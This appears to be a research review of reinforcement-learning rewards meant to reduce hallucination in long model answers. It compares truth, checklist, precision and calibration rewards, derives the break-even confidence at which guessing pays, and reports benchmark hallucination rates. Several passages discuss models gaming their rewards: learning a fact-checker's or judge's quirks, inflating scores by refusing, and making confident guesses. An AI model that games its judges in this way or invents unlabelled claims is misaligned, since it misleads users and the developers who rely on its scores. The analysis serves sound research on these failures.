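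| Model | Reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Qwen3-4B | Truth only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Qwen3-4B | Truth, detail and relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3-4B | Checklist only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
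| Qwen3-4B | Truth and checklist | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixed | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek 8B | None | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Truth only | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Truth, detail and relevance | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Checklist only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |
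| DeepSeek 8B | Truth and checklist | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Mixed | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |

Rewarding truth alone made answers safer but less detailed, while the checklist reward alone led to long answers that almost always contained an unsupported sentence. The mixed reward improved on the untrained model in both respects, but it raised Qwen's grounding by only 6 points, compared with 20 for the truth-only reward.

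The grounding figures make long answers look worse than they are, because a single unsupported sentence makes the whole answer count as not fully grounded. On the questions about documents, the Gemini judge rated 85.5% of the truth-only model's answers as fully grounded, with an average of 4.6 factual sentences per answer. With the mixed reward, 60.8% of answers were fully grounded, with an average of 15.5 factual sentences. If errors were independent, both results would mean that about 97% of sentences had support, compared with 92% for the untrained model. This rough calculation suggests that the mixed reward about tripled the number of factual sentences on this test without making individual sentences less reliable.

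Most of Qwen's drop in average coverage under the truth-only reward, from 0.459 to 0.334, comes from biographies without a reference text, where coverage fell from 0.39 to about 0.04. Coverage on that test fell similarly under every reward, including the checklist. The original 0.39 may be an anomaly, since the untrained DeepSeek model scored only 0.05 there. On the other three tests, the truth-only reward lowered average coverage only from 0.48 to 0.43, while the mixed reward raised it to 0.65. At least for Qwen, the case for checklists is therefore stronger than the overall averages suggest, and the case against the truth-only reward is weaker.

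The DeepSeek model lost much more content under the truth-only reward, and its coverage fell by more than half. In early runs, its answers shrank within a few steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. Adding a checklist to the truth reward brought coverage back above the original level, and the share of fully grounded answers hardly changed (0.499 against 0.512). The extra relevance term then lowered grounding to 0.382, so the mixed reward isn't clearly the better choice for this model.

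The ranking of the rewards reversed on the unfamiliar tasks. Truth-only training made both models worse at CL-bench and creative writing, while checklist-only training made both models better at them. Of the rewards that included a truth term, only the mixed reward improved both models on both tasks. For the DeepSeek model trained on truth, detail and relevance, the paper's text gives a creative-writing win rate of 0.008 and its table gives 0.024, but both figures show a large fall.

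These tasks favour checklist training, though, because CL-bench itself scores answers against checklists and a story has few facts to get wrong. The reversal is good evidence that training a model to avoid unsupported claims can make it worse at tasks where that caution has no use, but weaker evidence that checklist training makes a model more useful in general.

A checklist also doesn't penalise an answer's other content, so, as *Eat Your Precision* (2026) points out, a response can earn high coverage while including a lot of low-quality content. The paper adds a precision term that measures the share of an answer's content that is both correct and necessary. By this measure, true facts about immigration law lower the score of an answer about Leon Wildes, whereas ordinary factual precision would reward them.

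### Why the results for all-or-nothing rewards differ

Chen, Asai and colleagues found that an all-or-nothing reward removes false claims and keeps the rest, but *From Refuse to Richness* found that it removes required content and damages other abilities. Both can be right, because the experiments differ in several ways that affect the outcome.

The two teams also differed in how much they limited changes to the model during training. Chen, Asai and colleagues tuned the KL penalty and stopped early to protect the model's general abilities. Wang, Yang and colleagues list no KL penalty among their main settings, and their learning rate was three times as high. An all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for content, so a model trained with looser limits can be expected to drop more of it.

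The papers also define errors differently. The first counts a claim as an error only if the retrieved pages contradict it, so a claim they don't mention isn't counted. In the second, when a question comes with a document, the judge must mark a sentence as unsupported unless it finds clear evidence in that document. A model can avoid contradictions by leaving out claims it has low confidence in, but the second rule also gives it a reason to leave out true claims it has high confidence in when the document doesn't clearly support them.

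How many claims a model can cut without losing true ones depends on how often it was wrong before training. About 70% of the claims in the original Qwen3-8B's biographies were false, so it could drop more than half of its claims and keep nearly all the true ones. On document questions, roughly 92% of the untrained Qwen3-4B's sentences were supported. Truth-only training cut its answers from 9.7 factual sentences to 4.6, so most of the lost sentences must have been supported.

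The papers also measure usefulness differently. Chen, Asai and colleagues count correct claims and use general benchmarks, including mathematics and programming. A model can do well on all of these and still leave out the fact most needed to answer a question, an omission that only a checklist would reveal. Neither paper tests its reward under the other's training settings, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

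### Rewarding refusals and penalising thin answers

Most of the same group had earlier trained a model without a KL penalty, in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They combined short questions, some of them unanswerable, with long ones. On short questions, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a refusal 0.1, an error 0 and a badly formatted response −0.2. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the guess has more than a 10% chance of being right.

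For long answers, the reward is

$$f = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}},$$

where $f_{\text{claim}}$ is 1 only if every claim has support, and $p_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for faults such as meaningless repetition. The density penalty $p_{\text{density}}$ is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some extra detail and 1 for one that only just answers the question. A thin answer therefore loses at most 0.2, while a single unsupported claim costs 1.

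The shorter answers are unsurprising given such unequal penalties. The table gives the average number of true and false claims in Qwen3-4B's answers, calculated from the paper's figures. In the last version, the model also summarizes its reasoning, and the judge checks the summary.

| Test | Training | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | None | 7.1 | 1.4 |
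| Questions about documents | Answer checked | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Questions about documents | Reasoning summary checked | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Biographies | None | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| Biographies | Answer checked | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Biographies | Reasoning summary checked | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| LongFact | None | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| LongFact | Answer checked | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| LongFact | Reasoning summary checked | 14.3 | 0.4 |

On LongFact, where the model was already about 90% accurate, checking the answer alone removed 9.5 true claims and only 1.9 false ones. On biographies, the version with the reasoning summary did much better, adding true claims and removing most of the false ones. The researchers used that version in later experiments.

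Some of the improvement in accuracy came from refusals. The share of entirely correct biographies rose from 5% to 44%, but this measure counts a refusal as correct. The researchers read the answers and found that the trained model refused about 30% of requests, so refusals may account for most of the 44%.

Refusing was also quick to learn. On TriviaQA, the other model they trained, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, rapidly reduced its errors in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy rose only slightly at first and improved later. A developer who stops training too early could therefore get a model that has mainly learned to decline.

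The refusals also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half the training prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and half did not. When the researchers removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers tried two other ways to prevent answers with too little detail. Rewarding the number of claims relative to the original model's answer produced more claims but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's didn't increase the number of claims. They suspect the judge preferred the short, accurate answers because the original model's answers contained so many errors. A preference term can help with relevance, as it did for Llama, without adding much detail.

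They also compared their all-or-nothing claim score with a graded one. The graded score gave slightly more accurate claims, but little or no advantage in the share of entirely correct answers. In this set-up, partial credit seems to matter less than the strength of the reward terms that protect content.

### A checklist built from the model's own knowledge

A checklist from a stronger model can include facts that the model being trained hasn't learned, which encourages guessing. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building the checklist from answers by the model being trained.

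1. The original model answers each question eight times.
2. A second model splits the answers into claims, and a third checks the claims against Wikipedia.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant items, become the checklist. For Qwen2.5-14B, an average of 38 true claims per question leaves a checklist of 11.
4. The supported and refuted claims also serve as examples for training a *truthfulness model*, which estimates from the wording of a claim alone whether it is true.

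During training, a checker compares the answer with the checklist and counts the items that the answer states correctly ($a$), contradicts ($b$) or leaves out ($m$). The main part of the reward is

$$\kappa\,\frac{a}{a+b+m} + \gamma\,\frac{a}{a+b} + \mu\,\bar{s},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average truthfulness score over all the claims in the answer. If an answer gets six of eleven items right and one wrong, the first fraction is 0.55 and the second is 0.86. The truthfulness term is needed because the checklist can't detect an invented claim about something that isn't on it. Smaller terms cover general quality, format and excessive length.

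The checklists are ready before training starts, so the reward needs no web searches. Computing it took about 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for a method that looks up every claim. Preparing the checklists and the checking models took about 20 hours.

Li and colleagues varied the three weights while training Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki consists of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Recall again compares the number of supported claims with a target, whether or not answering the question requires them.

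| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.614 | 0.685 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.729 | 0.672 | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.776 | 0.704 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.633 | 0.793 | 36.8% |

The pattern resembles the one in *From Refuse to Richness*, but the checklist lowers precision less here. One likely reason is that the model has already stated every item on the list correctly at least once. Rewarding truthfulness alone nearly halved recall on LongWiki but slightly raised it on LongFact, so the same reward can shorten answers to one kind of question and not another.

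The win rates in the table are less impressive than they look because they come from comparisons with a base model, which hasn't been trained to hold a conversation. A test with the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-14B is more convincing. Training raised its LongFact recall from 0.412 to 0.686 and its precision from 0.788 to 0.808, and its new answers won 97.6% of comparisons with the original ones.

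A simpler reward, for precision plus the number of claims, gives much of the benefit of Li and colleagues' checklist method. They compared the two starting from a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The simpler reward gave a LongFact recall of 0.652 and a precision of 0.757, against 0.668 and 0.783 for the checklist method. The win rates differed more, at 70.3% against 79.3%, which may be because the checklist method led to better-chosen facts. Rewarding precision alone gave a recall of 0.406 and a win rate of 29.6%.

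The method's main weakness is that the checklist comes from the model's own eight answers. If none of them mentions a scientist's most important discovery, the checklist won't include it, and the reward won't penalise the model for leaving it out. Such a reward can teach a model to share more of what it knows, but not to recognise that something important is missing. Checklists from stronger models can reveal the gap, but they risk encouraging the model to fill it with a guess.

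### Model judges did nearly all the scoring

Language models scored nearly all of these answers, both in training and in the final tests. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check their results, citing an estimated cost of $4 to verify one long answer. They used different models to score answers in training and in testing, but both stages used VeriScore's method of extracting and checking claims. The count of refusals in *Enhancing Reliability* is a rare case where people read the outputs.

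Some of the experiments use the same judge in both training and evaluation. In *Enhancing Reliability*, GPT-OSS-120B supplied the training rewards and also graded the answers to questions about documents. In Li and colleagues' work, Qwen2.5-72B checked the claims that went into the checklists and later scored the test answers. A model that learned to satisfy the judge's biases would appear more accurate even if it were not.

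Judges can also score the same text very differently. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Gemini scored the untrained Qwen's coverage at 0.82 on biographies with a reference text, while GPT-OSS-120B scored it at 0.36. For the model trained with the mixed reward, the scores were 0.92 and 0.83. Coverage rose by 0.09 according to Gemini and by 0.47 according to GPT-OSS-120B.

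## Whether rewarding detail brings back guessing

A reward for detail gives a model a reason to add claims it isn't sure of. The strength of that reason depends on the formula, and for most of these rewards it can be measured by a *break-even probability*. Adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim's chance of being true is above this probability. The papers that propose the rewards don't report break-even probabilities, so the ones here are new calculations from the published formulas. They assume at first that the fact-checker is always right.

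### When one more claim raises the reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues score an answer with $T$ claims, $F$ of them supported, by adding a precision term, $F/(T+1)$, and a detail term, $\lambda \log(1+F)$. Suppose an answer has 30 claims, 20 of them supported, and the model could add another with probability $p$ of being supported. Without the detail term ($\lambda = 0$), adding the claim changes the expected score from $20/31$ to $(20+p)/32$, which is higher only if $p$ is above $20/31$, or about 0.645.

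That figure is also the answer's current score. Precision is an average, so a new item raises it only if the item scores above the current average. If the current score is $s = F/(T+1)$, the expected change from adding an item is $(p-s)/(T+2)$.

How likely a claim must be to raise the expected score therefore depends on the rest of the answer. Suppose a model is 80% sure of a birth year. If the answer has three other claims, each 95% likely to be true, its expected score is 0.71 and adding the year raises it. If the answer has twenty such claims, its expected score is 0.90 and adding the year lowers it. Padding an answer with easy facts can thus mean that including a harder, more useful one lowers the expected score. The reward also permits the most guessing on topics the model knows least about. In an answer about an obscure person, with only 10 of 30 claims supported, another claim raises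 the expected score if it has more than a 32% chance of being true.

The detail term lowers the break-even to

$$p^* = \frac{s}{1+\lambda\,(T+2)\,\ln\frac{F+2}{F+1}}.$$

| Detail weight $\lambda$ | Break-even, 20 of 30 claims supported | Break-even, 10 of 30 claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.645 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

The logarithm doesn't discourage guessing in long answers. It gives less credit for each extra true claim as the answer grows, but each false claim also lowers the fraction of supported claims by less. With 100 of 150 claims supported and $\lambda = 0.1$, adding a claim raises the expected reward if its probability of being supported is above 0.58, about the same threshold as for the shorter answer.

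The relevance term could matter more than a small detail weight. It adds 0.1 to the reward if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, while one false claim in the 30-claim answer lowers precision by only 0.02. If an impressive detail made the judge 10 percentage points more likely to prefer the answer, the break-even at $\lambda = 0$ would fall from 0.645 to 0.325. The judge might miss a false detail, since it is the original version of the model in training and probably makes many of the same factual errors.

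The published results agree with the direction of these calculations. With the relevance term included, unsupported claims per answer rose from 10.8 at $\lambda = 0$ to 12.8 at 0.01 and 17.0 at 0.1. But precision hardly changed, because 73% of the claims added by the last increase had support. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.01 added about six claims per answer, which is a lot for a change of 0.01 in the break-even, so some of the difference may be chance variation between runs. The experiments didn't include weights near 1, where the calculation predicts much more guessing.

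### All-or-nothing rewards and checklists

Under an all-or-nothing reward, adding a doubtful claim never raises the expected reward, but the loss can be very small. If the claim has probability $p$ of being true and the rest of the answer has probability $g$ of being free of errors, adding the claim lowers the expected reward from $g$ to $gp$, a loss of $g(1-p)$. For a claim with an even chance of being true, the loss is 0.45 when $g = 0.9$ but only 0.01 when $g = 0.02$.

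This may explain why the truth-only reward of Wang, Yang and colleagues didn't eliminate false biographies. Without a reference text, the trained Qwen3-4B wrote about eight factual sentences per biography, half as many as before training. But fewer than 1% of the biographies were free of unsupported sentences, so training had almost no successes to reinforce.

Their mixed reward is $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W$, for grounding, checklist coverage and relevance. If a checklist has eight required points, covering one more usually adds $0.4 \times 0.8/8 = 0.04$. Suppose the judge gives this credit whether or not the answer's claim about the point is true. Ignoring relevance, the guess gains 0.04 and costs $0.5g(1-p)$, so

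$$p^* = 1 - \frac{0.08}{g}.$$

At $g = 0.27$, roughly Qwen's average after training, the break-even is 0.70. At any $g$ below 0.08, every guess raises the expected reward.

The judge's prompt partly supports the assumption. The published version, which is abridged, tells the judge to mark each point as "covered" or "missing" without telling it to check whether the relevant claim is true. When a reference is available, however, each point comes with supporting evidence, so the judge could detect a wrong date. The results suggest that it does, because on the biographies without a reference text in the prompt, the model trained with the mixed reward wrote about 17 factual sentences each, but its coverage was only about 0.04. A judge that gave credit for false claims would surely have marked more of the required points as covered.

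Half the training questions had no document, and their checklists contain no evidence, so the judge might accept any year for a point such as "gives the year of birth". If the judge credits only true claims, the break-even becomes $0.5g/(0.5g+0.04)$, which is 0.77 at $g = 0.27$ and 0.38 at $g = 0.05$. The judge's strictness therefore matters most when the answer is likely to contain an error.

The checklist-only reward does not measure whether an answer is true, so a guess can never lower it. This reward produced the lowest share of fully grounded answers for both models.

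If Kalai and colleagues' threshold penalty is applied to each claim, the break-even confidence is $t$, however long or accurate the rest of the answer is. A developer can then reward detail and still require 90% confidence, although easy and irrelevant claims would earn as much as important ones. The incentive also doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. In Wu, Liu and colleagues' experiment on short answers, a model trained with stated thresholds hardly changed how often it refused.

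### False claims that pass the fact-checker

Real fact-checkers make mistakes, and the model learns from their verdicts even when they are wrong. Suppose a checker accepts a share $a$ of true claims and a share $b$ of false ones. A claim with probability $p$ of being true then passes with probability $ap + b(1-p)$, and this probability, rather than $p$, must exceed the break-even.

Evenly spread checker errors do little harm if the break-even is high. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, they lower the precision reward's break-even for the 30-claim answer only from 0.645 to 0.64. With a detail weight of 1, the same errors lower it from 0.26 to 0.08, so adding almost any guess raises the expected reward.

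The checker's errors are more serious when they are concentrated on one kind of claim. For example, if the checker accepts 70% of false statements about someone's influence, adding such a statement raises the precision reward even when the model has no evidence for it. An all-or-nothing reward still doesn't favour adding it, because a claim that passes adds nothing to the reward.

The opposite mistake, failing to find evidence for a true claim, removes useful information from answers. If a search finds evidence for only half of the true facts about an obscure scientist, a model scores higher under the precision reward by leaving out one of these facts, even if it is certain the fact is true.

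It is hard to say how large these effects are in practice. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that their model may have learned the checker's quirks. The gains held up when the final tests used different checking models, but a weakness in VeriScore's method would affect both training and testing.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with human raters is reassuring about GPT-4o's ratings overall, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4o accepts a false claim, which a developer needs to know here.

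Disagreements between the two judges in Wang, Yang and colleagues' tests give a rough minimum for how often a judge is wrong about a whole answer. On biographies by the DeepSeek model trained for truth, detail and relevance, Gemini rated 15.6% fully grounded and GPT-OSS-120B rated 41.4%. The judges therefore disagreed on at least about 26% of the biographies, so at least one of them misjudged about 13% or more. This was the widest gap in the tests. The error rate for single claims could be much lower, since one disputed sentence can change the verdict on a whole biography.

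Another result looks more like exploitation. On biographies with a reference text, the mixed reward raised Qwen's share of fully grounded answers from 12% to 38% according to GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 17% to 21% according to Gemini. This gap could mean that the model learned to satisfy one type of judge, or that the judges treat borderline sentences differently. On questions about documents, the gain was about 14 points with either judge. People would need to check the disputed answers to tell whether the model learned to write better-supported text or text that GPT-OSS accepts more easily.

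### Training for correct answers alone

Developers often train reasoning models on mathematics and programming by rewarding correct answers alone, so the break-even probability is zero.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether reinforcement finetuning makes models answer questions that have no answer. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model didn't know. On unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. After training, all four models refused at most 16% of the questions in each of three unanswerable sets. They call this loss of refusals the *hallucination tax*. Even before training, though, Qwen attempted 70% of the unanswerable word problems.

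One example was a problem about a list of consecutive integers, with the starting number removed. The model trained on correct answers assumed that the list had 18 numbers and gave a definite answer. A version also trained on unanswerable problems found that many lists would fit and replied "I don't know".

To train that second version, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the word problems rose to 85%, while its accuracy on five sets of solvable problems fell by 0 to 7 points. Some of that loss may come from faulty examples, since about 13% of the altered problems the researchers checked weren't valid. The smallest model barely learned to refuse when 10% of the problems were unanswerable and needed about 30%.

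This training teaches a model to recognise missing information, which isn't the same as recognising its own ignorance. Let $u$ be the chance that a question has no answer, and $p$ the chance that an attempt is right when an answer exists. Refusing earns $u$ on average and attempting earns $(1-u)p$. When a question clearly has an answer, $u$ is close to zero, so even a wild guess earns at least as much as a refusal.

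Shi and colleagues say that the refusals carry over to factual questions. Qwen's refusal rate on one set of these rose from 9% to 99%, but every question in the set was unanswerable, and the researchers tested solvable questions only in mathematics. A model that refused every factual question would score even higher, so the experiment doesn't show whether Qwen learned useful caution or a general refusal to answer factual questions.

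Other evidence comes from comparing finished reasoning models with ordinary ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that long answers from DeepSeek-R1 had a factual precision of 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. QwQ-32B scored 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B wrote more supported claims than Qwen2.5-32B, so it partly traded accuracy for detail. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote fewer supported claims than DeepSeek-V3 and was still less accurate, so extra detail can't be the whole explanation.

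Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six such pairs and found more hallucination in the reasoning models on all three of their tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because in four of the pairs the reasoning model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's text. One of the tests also asks the model to choose between two supplied answers, so an error there means the model misjudged an answer, not that it made one up.

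They then read 200 cases from that test in which V3 was right and R1 was wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. A reward for the final answer alone doesn't penalise a false step if the answer is still right.

Li and Ng also give three theoretical reasons why training might fail to remove errors:

- **Rare successes make learning noisy.** If a model is right with probability $p$, the variance of its learning signal relative to the squared average is $(1-p)/p$, which is 99 at $p = 0.01$.
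- **The model has to keep exploring.** To find answers that earn the reward, it must keep giving some probability to answers whose truth it can't yet judge.
- **Confident errors can persist.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer receives 0 every time, and nothing in the group shows it a better answer.

The last point explains well why a false belief survives training, but not why training would create new ones. The second point is closer to an assumption than a result, since the proof requires a minimum probability for unexplored answers. The lack of a penalty for guessing seems a simpler explanation of the lost refusals.

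Li and Ng's proposed fix checks each sentence of the reasoning against evidence and scores it 1 if supported, −1 if contradicted and 0 if irrelevant. It adds the average score to the reward for the final answer. It also reverses the training signal for false sentences in otherwise successful responses, so that training discourages them. Li and Ng found fewer hallucinations and better mathematical reasoning on Qwen and Llama models. But the method also reinforces supported sentences in responses with a wrong final answer, which might encourage true but irrelevant reasoning.

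Not every study finds that reasoning training increases hallucination. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that hallucination generally falls when developers first fine-tune a model on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning. Either stage alone introduced subtler hallucinations. This fits the results of Shi and colleagues, who skipped the fine-tuning, but fits less well with DeepSeek-R1, which had both stages and still made more errors in long answers. The kind of question may matter, since the study notes that DeepSeek reported a gain for R1 on SimpleQA, where each answer is a single short fact.

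### How often leading models guess

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis tracks guessing with a set of factual questions on subjects including law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't get fully right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false. The rate doesn't catch lucky guesses, which count as correct. It also ignores stated confidence, so a wrong answer labelled "10% sure" counts the same as one given without a hedge.

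The table shows results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The Gemini models ran at high effort and the others at maximum effort.

| Model | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
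| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

A low hallucination rate can mean fewer correct answers. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate for Argon, against 63% and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Argon was therefore wrong on about 7.5% of all questions and Astra on about 19%. If errors carry no penalty, Astra is clearly better. If an error cancels one right answer, the two models are almost level, at about 42 and 44. If it cancels three, Argon scores about 27 and Astra about 6.

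More guessing can sometimes be worthwhile. From Argon to Carbon on the newer test, accuracy rose from 48% to 58%, while wrong answers rose from about 2% to 5% of all questions. Carbon gave about four more right answers for each additional wrong one. Some of these gains presumably came from better knowledge rather than more guessing.

Guessing has both fallen and risen over time. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that leading models got only slightly more questions right than wrong. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy had risen modestly. The rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests measure only models' answers, so they don't show which training objective, if any, produced the differences between developers.

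### Flat inventions and labelled guesses

If a model has a 30% chance of being right about a birth year, "He was born in 1949" and "I'd put 1949 at 30%" are both guesses, but only the second has a label that warns the reader. Training objectives reward the two very differently. The table shows when each kind of guess has a higher expected reward than leaving the claim out, assuming the checker ignores the label.

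| Objective | Flat guess | Guess with its true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | Always | Always |
| Precision and detail | Above the answer's break-even | The same |
| All-or-nothing truth | Never | Never |
| Truth and checklist | Above a break-even that can fall to zero | The same |
| Threshold penalty | Above $t$ | The same |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | Above 0.5 | Always |
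| Reader's log score | Always | Above about 0.03% |

A flat guess isn't the best response under either of the last two objectives, although the reader's score appears to permit one because an answer that leaves out every candidate earns the minimum. When answers are scored for correctness and confidence, a flat guess with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.4, while the same guess labelled as 30% likely averages 0.09. In general, honest labelling scores $(1-p)^2$ higher, where $p$ is the chance that the guess is right. These objectives penalize confident invention but encourage the model to offer unlikely candidates.

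Rewards for detail in long answers can discourage unlikely claims, but their formulas ignore stated confidence. Where they do encourage guessing, they therefore give the model no incentive to label its guesses. For the same reason, the model can't increase its reward by changing the confidence it states.

A developer could combine the two approaches by scoring each claim for correctness and confidence, then subtracting a fixed penalty $k$ for including it. A claim whose stated confidence matches its probability $p$ of being correct would earn $p^2 - k$ on average, so including it would raise the reward only if $p$ were above $\sqrt{k}$. A penalty of 0.25 would put that threshold at one half. Training might still fail, because Liu and Wang's joint reward for truth and calibration led their model to state high confidence in every claim.

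The confidence labels also have to be accurate. The model that Wu, Liu and colleagues trained on mathematics stated about 50% confidence on average on SimpleQA but answered only 6% of the questions correctly. A user who gains 1 from a true answer and loses 0.5 from a false one would act on an answer labelled 50%, but at 6% accuracy would lose about 0.41 per answer on average.
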